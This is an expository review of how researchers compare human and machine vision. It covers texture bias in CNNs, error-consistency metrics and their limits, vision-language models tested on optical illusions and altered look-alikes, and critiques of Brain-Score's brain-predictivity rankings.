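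The preference for texture came largely from the training photographs. The researchers tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels square, too small to show the outline of anything. It still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network managed only 10 percent when they trained and tested it on these, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81 percent of the time. (It also coped better with most image distortions.)

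This fits poorly with the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins used sorting photographs into a thousand categories as their example of a task hard enough to make solutions converge, yet classifiers can evidently do it with a method that people don't use.

A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network favours, but not how much the network depends on either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore suppressed shape, texture and colour cues instead, and tested people and networks on the altered images. They found that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, which might mean the curve of an ear rather than the outline of the cat, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. This may be compatible with the earlier finding of texture bias, since covering a cat in elephant skin probably disturbs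 the curve of its ear as well. If so, CNNs do differ from people, but "texture bias" is a poor name for the difference. In the same tests, reliance on each cue also varied by field, with models for medical images depending more on colour and models for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

### Networks that agree with each other

When Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied error consistency to the shape-texture pictures, people had an average κ of 0.331 with one another. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with them. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

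They may be right, but the figure of 0.068 exaggerates the case. Participants were told that there was no right answer, but this analysis scored the shape as correct, so a network that answered "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin was wrong. By that standard, people were right about 78 percent of the time and ResNet-50 only 18 percent. With accuracies so far apart, κ cannot exceed about 0.12, even if the person correctly classifies every picture that the network does. Much of the gap between 0.068 and 0.331 therefore reflects the network's preference for texture, which had already been measured. Training on repainted pictures led another network to choose the shape 81 percent of the time, and it reached a κ of 0.195.

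Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. Similar errors are not sufficient because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (multiple realisability). The claim that they are necessary needs some qualification, since people presumably share most of their visual machinery, yet their κ with one another was only about a third. Lapses of attention and differences in individual experience lower κ even when the mechanism is the same, so a model's κ with people should be compared with the κ between people rather than with 1.

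A much larger study followed in 2021. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues) compared 85,120 responses from 90 people with those of 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each used a single kind of alteration, such as sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve included blur, noise, rotation and reduced contrast, most of them at several strengths. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, but a substantial gap in error consistency remained.

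| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.3 million | 0.434 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models, but its κ was almost the same as that of AlexNet, which got fewer than half of the images right. CLIP, which learned to match images with text, had the highest κ. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain this, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. To test whether CLIP had learned from better labels, the researchers used it to relabel ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result, but this brought no strong improvement. Training a ResNet-50 by CLIP's method also gave poor results. CLIP's advantage seems to come from some combination of its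 architecture and training.

On five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and more accurate models had higher κ. On the other twelve, the models were more accurate than people, and κ did not rise with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues interpret the first pattern as progress towards human-like errors. Some of it may be, but the limit on κ would push the results in the same direction, because the highest possible κ rises as a less accurate model approaches human accuracy and falls as a more accurate model moves further above it.

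The networks agreed with one another much more than with people, and the training data seem to explain much of this. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version, had a κ of only 0.10. On silhouettes the difference nearly vanished, with κ at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks find the same shortcuts in the same photographs. Shared mistakes may therefore be better evidence of similar training data than of similar design.

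### Copied answers and error bars

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to interpret κ. It treats the network as if it copied whether the person was right or wrong on some share of the images, and was right or wrong independently of the person on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so the network in the first example, with a κ of 0.375, behaves as if it had copied the person on 37.5 percent of the images.

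If a network and a person differ in accuracy, κ equals the share of answers the network copied from the person, multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. A network that is right 95 percent of the time can have copied at most a quarter of its answers from a person who is right 80 percent of the time, because a fifth of those copied answers would be wrong, and that already accounts for all of the network's mistakes. At that limit the factor is about 1.4, so κ would be about 0.35.

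The factor disappears if the person is right on exactly half of the images, and Klein and colleagues strongly recommend designing experiments that way when the models differ in accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but still limits it, since a network with 95 percent accuracy cannot score above 0.10 against a person who is right half the time. Their practical advice, however, is to aim for an accuracy of about 75 percent and never more than 90, with at least 1,000 trials per observer.

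Klein and colleagues ask for so many trials because κ is noisy. Earlier papers usually reported it as a single number, without estimating how much it might change with another set of images. Klein and colleagues estimate this variation by bootstrapping. From an experiment with 400 images, they draw 400 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate κ for this sample, repeat the procedure many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this range was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 study.

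When they applied the method to the 2021 data, they still found that people agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with people. Most of the finer ranking was uncertain, because each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours. The order as a whole was more stable. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original list and the resampled ones averaged 0.88, which means that about 94 percent of pairs of models kept their order. They found the same uncertainty in the rankings of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and uses error consistency as one of its tests. A CLIP-trained model came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. Someone who picks a model because it is a few places higher on such a list is probably relying on noise.

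### Which wrong answer

Error consistency doesn't distinguish a system that mistakes bears for cats from one that mistakes them for books, because it counts both labels as wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues propose misclassification agreement to capture this difference. It uses only the images that both observers got wrong and applies κ to the labels they gave. In the first example there were ten such images. If the person and the network gave the same wrong label on six of them, and two matches were expected by chance, misclassification agreement would be (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If they matched on only two, it would be 0, while error consistency would be 0.375 in both cases.

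Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare these shared mistakes to those on a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading. Similarly, almost any system that has learned to recognize cats may mistake a blurred image of a bear for a cat.

Error consistency and misclassification agreement often give different results. Some pairs of observers had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly damaged images, because they failed on the same images but mistook them for different things. Misclassification agreement also distinguished Inception, a CNN whose internal representations differed from those of other CNNs, while error consistency largely did not. In general, pairs of networks that made similar errors also had similar internal representations. This supports using behaviour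 as a guide to representation, but only between machines, because the study had no recordings of human brain activity.

Misclassification agreement also has a weakness, because it discards every image that either observer got right. If a network with 95 percent accuracy and a person with 80 percent accuracy make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong on about one image in a hundred, which is too few to compare.

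### Sorting the test by human difficulty

Image distortions such as blur and reduced contrast have no obvious common scale of difficulty, so averaging over all of them mixes easy images with nearly impossible ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put the distortions on one scale by measuring how much each harmed human performance. They converted people's accuracies to log-odds, took the average for each distortion at each strength, subtracted the average for undistorted images, and divided the difference by the standard deviation for undistorted images.

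Using 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021, they found that the scores fell into four groups: little or no effect, moderate difficulty, severe difficulty, and pure guessing by people. They left out the last group because two observers who are both guessing have no strategies to compare. They scored each of 31 models by averaging its error consistency and misclassification agreement and dividing by the human figure.

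The ranking of models changed with the difficulty of the images. On moderately difficult images, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On severely difficult images, vision transformers' errors were more human-like, and the error consistency of CNNs fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. Models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of difficulty. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

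Xu, Dickens and colleagues suggest that mild damage to an image leaves both shape and texture partly visible, so a system that uses one can give the same answers as a system that uses the other. Heavy damage would remove only some cues, and the two systems would then begin to fail on different images. If they are right, high agreement on clear or slightly degraded photographs is weak evidence of a shared mechanism and a poor guide to what a model will do in thick fog.

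People tended to fail on the same moderately difficult images and often gave the same wrong label. On severely difficult images, their mistakes varied more from person to person, leaving little shared pattern that a model could be expected to reproduce.

### Giving people and networks the same test

People and image classifiers may also make different mistakes because of how researchers tested them. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it shows on a particular occasion.

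The 2018 experiments on texture faced this problem. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which could mean that they had learned little about shape. But they had been trained on photographs and never on silhouettes, so they might have learned about shape but been unable to use it on such unfamiliar pictures. The researchers made the cat with elephant skin partly to avoid this problem, since it looks more like an ordinary photograph. They later trained ResNet-50 to use shape, which shows that the design can learn to do so, but not whether the original network had learned about shape.

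Viewing time also affects the comparison. In the 2021 study, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise. The short exposure was meant to limit the signals the brain normally sends back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, because most of the networks have no such feedback. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it also means the models surpassed people who had only a glimpse of each image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. People might also make different mistakes, so the published κ values apply only to brief viewing.

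The answer options also affect the comparison. Most people can't name a hundred breeds of dog, so participants chose from sixteen everyday categories, after 320 practice trials. The ImageNet networks had been trained on 1,000 categories and got no practice with the sixteen. The researchers converted the networks' output by averaging the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belonged to each everyday category. Averaging stops dogs from having an advantage because ImageNet contains so many breeds, and it is the best method in theory when the sixteen categories are equally common. But it can change the answer. Suppose a network spreads a probability of 0.90 evenly over a hundred breeds of dog and gives 0.02 to a category with only one class. "Dog" then scores 0.009, so the other category becomes the network's answer. If the image shows a dog, that answer counts as a mistake in the error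 consistency calculation, even though the network gave dogs a total probability of 0.90.

Researchers' choice of images can also create a difference between people and models. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons. They discuss a 2016 experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a tiny change in the image greatly changed how many people recognised it. The "recognition gap" measures this difference, so if 90 percent of people recognise one crop and 20 percent recognise the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops, and Ullman and colleagues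 concluded that human vision uses features that the algorithms lacked.

But they had chosen the crops by finding where people failed, which made a large human gap almost inevitable. Funke and colleagues report that when images were selected by where a machine failed, in a 2019 experiment, the network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one.

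## Vision-language models shown optical illusions and altered copies of them

Optical illusions are pictures that people picked out because human vision gets them wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, like the tail of an arrow. The line with the tail fins looks longer, even after someone has measured both. A system that simply measured the lines would not make this mistake, so a machine that makes it in the same direction as people may be processing the picture in a similar way. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, suggests that a system that could have learned many different algorithms, but falls for the same illusions as people, may have learned an algorithm like theirs.

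In terms of the earlier calculation, sharing an illusion is a discriminating test only if few systems unlike people would pass it. That assumption is reasonable for a network trained only on photographs, but much less safe for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their training data contain many explanations of the Müller-Lyer illusion, so a model could give the human answer, or the textbook correction, without comparing the lines.

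### Look-alikes with no illusion in them

Ullman took ten well-known illusions and made a look-alike of each with the trick removed. In the Müller-Lyer look-alike, the lines actually have very different lengths. The drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck, and the grid in which people see grey blobs that aren't there became a grid with real grey blobs. Nearly every illusion also had a simple control, such as a single plain triangle for the question of how many triangles the image contained. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, answered questions about these images in December 2024.

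Each answer scored 1 if it resembled a human response and 0 if it did not. For an illusion, a model scored 1 either by reporting what people see ("the red circle is bigger") or by recognising the trick ("it seems bigger, but they are the same"). For look-alikes and controls, only the correct answer scored 1. People should score close to 1 on all three kinds of image. A model that answered each question the same way for every image would average about 0.5 on all three.

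GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions best, and they also reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five models had more mixed results, which Ullman attributes to generally poor performance. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions.

The models also described illusions in some of the plain controls, which Ullman had not expected. He concluded that the controls had turned out to be look-alikes themselves. The wording may also have contributed. For one control, the models were asked whether some horizontal lines were crooked or straight, which people seldom ask except when discussing an illusion.

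Ullman had no human participants and was the only judge of the models' answers. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, fixed both problems by testing 52 people and using multiple-choice questions. They also asked separately which circle *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 percent of the genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 did so for 60.7 percent. The human participants' majority answers were correct on both questions for 62.5 percent.

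Shinozaki and colleagues then checked how each model did on the look-alikes of the illusions it had got completely right. GPT-4o got both answers right on only 14.3 percent of these look-alikes and Claude 3.5 on none, while people got them all right. The models' usual mistake was to answer that one circle appeared bigger but that the two were really the same size, which is the textbook answer to the genuine illusion.

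The controls also complicate this explanation. On images that kept the real difference but removed the misleading surroundings, GPT-4o got both answers right 52.4 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 only 11.8 percent. Claude erred almost as often without the illusion's distinctive parts as with them, so recognising a famous figure can't be the whole cause. The model may have tended to call similar things the same.

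### Measuring the drop in accuracy

To separate these causes, Sun, Li and colleagues built a larger test called VI-Probe, described in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026). It covers 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, 7 of colour or brightness and 9 of orientation. They altered each original at ten strengths so that the correct answer reversed, for example by making two equal lines unequal. They also made matched controls, which keep the lines or circles in question but remove the arrowheads or other misleading parts. Fifteen models answered each question in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"), and a model got credit for an image only if both answers were right.

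GPT-5 was right on 91.72 percent of the original illusions and 4.45 percent of the altered ones. Some of that drop came from the difficulty of seeing small differences, since its accuracy on the controls also fell, from 96.55 to 52.24 percent. Sun and colleagues divide one drop by the other to get what they call the illusion multiplier:

(91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97

The alteration therefore reduced GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the misleading parts were present. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 percent at every strength of alteration, even where people notice the change about 95 percent of the time.

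| Model (results from January 2026) | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 46.21% | 47.41% | 55.86% | 66.14% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
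| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Averaging a model's scores on original and altered illusions can hide how it answers. GPT-5 gives nearly the same answer whether or not the picture has changed, while GPT-5-Nano is right about half the time on each kind. Yet their averages are 48.09 and 46.81 percent, which makes both appear to be guessing. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a test in May 2025. Five models averaged 50.87 percent on six illusions and their altered copies. All five could name every illusion and give the textbook answer, but they were right on only 23.74 percent of the altered copies.

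The multiplier can also mislead. It ignores the direction of a change, and a low value can have several causes, so a low value doesn't show that a model sees well. GPT-5-Nano has a low multiplier because its accuracy on illusions barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has one because it did so badly on the altered controls, which contained no illusion to recall. It also gave the same yes-or-no answer to both forms of the question 46.82 percent of the time, so its trouble may have been with the wording rather than the image.

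### What each study counts as a good answer

Ullman scored models on whether they responded like people, while Sun and colleagues scored them on whether their answers were physically correct. These standards conflict on the original illusions, as three possible answers about the Müller-Lyer lines show.

| Answer about two equal lines | Ullman | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One line is longer (the one that looks longer to people) | 1 | wrong |
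| One line looks longer, but they are equal | 1 | right |
| They are equal (with no mention of an illusion) | 0 | right |

GPT-5's 91.72 percent therefore doesn't measure how closely it resembles people. Someone who had never heard of these illusions would do badly on the originals and well on the altered copies, once the real differences were large enough to see. GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, like a person who has read about the illusions and doesn't look closely at the picture.

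A different weakness of Ullman's scoring is that a model fooled by the picture and a model that has learned what people say about it can both score 1, although only the first result would suggest that the model processes the picture in a similar way to people.

### Whether the models recall or see

The best evidence that GPT-5 was recalling answers comes from pictures in which the shapes to be compared had been removed. The Ebbinghaus illusion surrounds one of two equal circles with larger circles and the other with smaller ones, which makes the two look unequal. When Sun and colleagues removed the two central circles and asked whether they were the same size, GPT-5 answered every time as if they were there and equal, which the Claude and Qwen models never did. GPT-5 also answered that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion were equal when only the arrowheads and fins remained, but this result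 is weaker evidence because the arrowheads and fins still mark out two equal gaps.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to set aside what they knew and judge only by what the image showed. With these instructions, GPT-5's accuracy on the altered size illusions rose from 1.98 to 65.95 percent, about the same as on the altered controls. It had evidently been able to see many of the differences before the instructions changed. More puzzlingly, its accuracy on the original size illusions fell from 98.35 to 14.05 percent, while its accuracy on the original controls stayed at 100 percent.

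Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 switches between recalling and looking, and cannot balance the two. They may be right, but GPT-5 may also have a human-like illusion that recall had been hiding. With the new instructions, GPT-5 could still tell that two plain lines were equal, but it usually failed once they had arrowheads and fins. A system fooled by the illusion would do the same, and so would one that took the instructions as a hint to reverse its stock answer whenever a picture resembled a famous illusion. Sun and colleagues asked only whether the lines were equal. Asking which was longer would have shown whether GPT-5's errors went in the same direction as people's.

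Other models seem to fail for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both the illusions and the controls, which gives a multiplier of 1.01. Sun and colleagues describe this as competition between perception and memory. In support of that, its accuracy on altered illusions varied between 22 and 40 percent with the strength of the change, while GPT-5's stayed nearly constant. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the misleading parts merely made the picture harder to read, since they lowered Opus's score by about 21 points on both original and altered images. The Qwen2.5 models did badly on altered controls as well, and Sun and colleagues attribute their failures mainly to weak vision.

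These results are good evidence against a single explanation for every model. They are weaker evidence about model families, because GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 behave so differently from the larger models in the same families. Even one model can vary from illusion to illusion, as Qwen3-VL-235B did when it was right on 99 percent of the altered Müller-Lyer images and none of the altered Ebbinghaus ones.

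### Models released later in 2026

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a competition entry, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75 percent unaided on a sample of original and altered illusions. The team raised this to 98.41 percent by editing the images, tailoring the questions and taking a majority vote over five answers. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, they cut out the two central circles and laid one over the other. On the full set of 630 images, the system still scored higher on originals (98.57 percent) than on altered copies (82.38 percent). Zha and colleagues argue that editing an image stops the model from recognising the illusion and reciting facts about it. But removing the surrounding circles would also help a model that was fooled by them.

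Questions about photographs of confusing real scenes are harder to answer from memory. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on questions about 650 such photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.39 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 59.22 percent. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) used scenes such as a full mug of milk that seems to be upside down. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 85.46 percent of the open-ended questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 69.58 percent and GPT-5.5 answered 50.50 percent. Another Gemini model drafted the questions and graded the answers for this test, which may have favoured Gemini. Both tests count an answer as correct if it describes what is really there. A wrong answer could mean that the model shares people's first impression, or just that it misread the scene.

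By October 2026, the leading models rarely fell for the classic illusions. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) recreated ten types of illusion from an experiment with 256 people and measured the illusion effect as the error rate when the surroundings misled minus the error rate when they helped. Claude Opus 5.5 showed 1 percent of the human effect, GPT-6 Sol 8 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 percent. These results are much better than GPT-5's in January, though the task may explain some of the difference. The models had to choose the longer line or the larger disc, so they couldn't answer with a memorised "they are equal".

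Chen also asked the models what percentage of adults would choose each option. Their estimates reproduced 65 percent (Sol), 76 percent (Opus) and 85 percent (Gemini) of the human effect, so the models could largely predict how people respond to illusions that hardly affected their own answers. When Chen told Gemini to answer as a young adult, the illusion effect in its own answers rose from 20 to 84 percent of the human effect. A model can evidently produce human-like errors on request, which is a problem for any test whose wording invites it to take a human point of view.

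"Which line looks longer?" may be a question of that kind. In October 2026, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) compared it with "Which line is actually longer?", using new drawings of 25 illusions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time when asked what was actually the case. When asked how things looked, with its reasoning mode on, it gave the illusory answer 87 percent of the time, even though the prompt had just stated the truth.

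That wording ("Even so, which line looks longer?") pushes a model to pick a side, so Watanabe checked whether the models picked the same side as people. Half of the illusion drawings were reversed copies, for example with the arrowheads and tail fins swapped, so a model that always answered "top" or "left" would have matched the human choice 50 percent of the time. Sonnet matched it 85 percent of the time on average, and every time for the Müller-Lyer illusion. For a few other figures, the models gave the illusory answer about the controls too. They reported a triangle in at least 90 percent of cases even after Watanabe had rotated the notched discs that make people see one.

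Sonnet can't have relied on a memorised picture of the Müller-Lyer lines, since it had to notice which line had which fins, but it may have applied a memorised rule that people find the line with the tail fins longer. Watanabe accepts that the data can't settle whether it did, and Chen's finding that models can estimate human answers makes the rule a serious possibility. Look-alikes of the kind Ullman used would have helped, but Watanabe tested real differences in length only on plain lines.

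An illusion absent from models' training data avoids this problem. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of eleven dots on the right. The line points at the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. None of the four models asked to name the illusion could do so in 80 attempts. In tests from May 2026, five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the same kind of mistake, and only 2 of their 299 answers were correct.

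This is the strongest evidence against simple recall, but it comes from one picture, in which the correct dot is at the top, so every possible error is in the same direction as people's errors. The scale runs from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the bottom one, and a model that always chose the middle dot would score 5. The two Qwen models scored 4.91 and 4.95, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.17, and people scored 4.15. Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting the correct dot in the middle of the column in future versions, which would show whether the models share the human bias or are just guessing near the centre.

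Watanabe and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A linear fit to the output of its vision component located the correct dot to within about 0.7 of a dot, while the model's own answers were off by more than four dots. Halfway through the language component, "1" was briefly the most likely answer, before later layers replaced it with "5". They suggest that the model absorbed a general human bias from the way people describe images. If so, its error resembles the human one because it learned from human descriptions, and its vision component need not work like human vision.

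A model's errors can closely match people's in size but have a different cause. Among the open models that Chen tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Müller-Lyer effect 99 percent as large as the human one. Chen then tested the two kinds of line ending separately and found that only the outward fins misled the model, whereas both kinds mislead people. The model was including part of the outward fins in the line's length. When it estimated lengths in pixels, it added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin, and moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82 percent of the effect.

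## Vision networks that predict brain activity

A network can give the same answers as people for unrelated reasons, so many researchers compare its internal activity with a brain's instead. They show the same photographs to a network and to a person or monkey, and record activity in the visual cortex. Electrodes record the firing of individual neurons in monkeys, while studies of people usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Networks that have learned to label photographs predict these recordings well enough that many papers call them the best current models of human vision. Whether that is true depends a good deal on how researchers score the predictions and which photographs they use.

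### Three ways to score a network

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with a brain's neurons, so researchers can't compare them individually. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares two similarity matrices. The researcher measures how far apart each pair of pictures is in the brain's activity, does the same for the network, and correlates the two sets of distances. The invented example below uses four pictures, which make six pairs.

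| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| car and bus | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| cat and car | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| cat and bus | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| dog and car | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| dog and bus | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **Correlation with the brain** | | **0.89** | **0.97** |

Network A responds to the objects in the pictures, while network B responds only to a small coloured patch added to its copy of each picture. The patch is 0 centimetres from the left edge for the cat, 1 for the dog, 5 for the car and 7 for the bus. Network B has no information about animals or vehicles, but it gets the higher score because the patch is in a similar position in pictures that produce similar brain responses.

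Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also works pair by pair, but with products instead of distances. The researcher subtracts each unit's average response, then multiplies the vectors for two pictures entry by entry and adds up the results. Doing this for every pair of pictures, and for each picture with itself, gives a table *K* for the network and a table *L* for the brain. The score is

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

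where each sum runs over the whole table. A score of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from their overall scale. If each system has only one number per picture, CKA is just the square of the correlation between the two lists of numbers.

For linear prediction, the researcher fits a weighted sum of the network's units to the responses of one neuron (or one block of tissue) at a time, then tests each fit on pictures that weren't used in the fitting. This is an easier test than RSA, because a feature that hardly affects the distances between the network's responses to different pictures can still get a large weight.

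Predicting brain activity can be too forgiving a test to tell models apart. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with human fMRI recordings, with and without reweighting their features. Once trained and reweighted, networks with very different designs all predicted the recordings well.

### What Brain-Score averages

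Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues launched in 2018, combines many such comparisons into a public ranking. Its brain tests mostly use linear prediction. They cover four areas along the route visual signals take through the cortex: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. For each area, Brain-Score uses whichever stage of the network predicts best on separate data.

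By 2022 people had submitted more than 200 networks to Brain-Score. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) examined the data behind the scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. The scores for the inferior temporal cortex came from five studies, which used three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. In one study, macaques saw thousands of pictures of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The experimenters varied each object's size, position and angle, but Brain-Score averaged over these variations and gave each network a single number.

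It also averaged the behavioural results. Half of the behavioural score came from the 17 sets of altered images in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who designed them partly to test whether networks recognise objects by shape. After averaging, a network that did well on photographs and badly on sketches could tie with one that was mediocre on both.

Two tests of the same brain area can also disagree. Brain-Score had two sets of V1 recordings, and the networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One small network, a version of MobileNet, scored 0.783 on one set, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the other, which put it outside the top 110. Its average of 0.514 doesn't describe how well it predicts either set.

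### The trouble with uncontrolled photographs

Bowers and colleagues' main objection would apply even with better data. Many features vary together in an ordinary collection of photographs, so a network that predicts the brain's responses to the photographs may be using the same features as the brain or different ones that are correlated with them, and the score doesn't show which. Bowers and colleagues contrast such studies with controlled experiments, which change one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about it.

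Network B in the table has real counterparts. Some of the same researchers had added pixels to photographs to indicate the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixels and ignore the objects, even when there was only a single added pixel that people could hardly see. The group then trained a network on photographs with informative patches and compared it with recordings from macaques. They could raise or lower its RSA score by moving the patches. With the best placement, it scored as high as networks that had learned from ImageNet and from clean photographs. The position of the patches made no difference for a network that had not learned to use them.

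Linear prediction had a similar weakness. In work still unpublished in 2022, the patch networks predicted the activity of macaque neurons far better when the patches were present, wherever they were.

The experiment establishes only that a network can score high without sharing the brain's features. Nobody thinks the top networks on Brain-Score rely on patches placed to imitate a monkey's brain, but ordinary photographs can cause a similar problem. Cat shape and cat fur usually appear together, so a network that tracks fur could predict neurons that respond to shape. Few pictures in a brain benchmark separate the two, as the cat with elephant skin does.

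Other findings also suggest that systems quite unlike a brain can predict its activity. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that even untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain recordings fairly well. Another study they cite found that networks predict better when their activity varies along more independent directions, whatever their design or training, perhaps because the linear fit then has more independent signals to combine. Good scores also don't always carry over to new images. When Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam used a more powerful fMRI design in 2021, familiar objects produced high RSA scores only between V1 and the early stages of networks, and unfamiliar objects produced no high scores at any stage. These findings bear on the contravariance principle, whose defenders argued that brain activity is too hard to predict by coincidence.

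### The argument over Brain-Score

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique with 29 commentaries. In one of them, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complained that the critics disputed the leading models without offering alternatives, and preferred a separate model for each phenomenon to public benchmarks on which anyone can compare models. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that the community can add any test Brain-Score lacks, and described how this was already happening.

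In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues said they did not object to public benchmarks and were building one themselves, called MindSet, from controlled psychology experiments. (DNNs are deep neural networks, which have many layers.) They welcomed the plan to add a controlled study of how people use the overall arrangement of a shape, but said Brain-Score's scoring method would also have to change for such studies. Suppose that scrambling a shape lowers people's accuracy from 90 to 50 percent. A network that gets 70 percent right on both intact and scrambled shapes would match the human average even though scrambling has no effect on its accuracy.

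That requirement seems fair, and a benchmark could meet it. The benchmark would have to score differences between conditions, which are harder to turn into a ranking.

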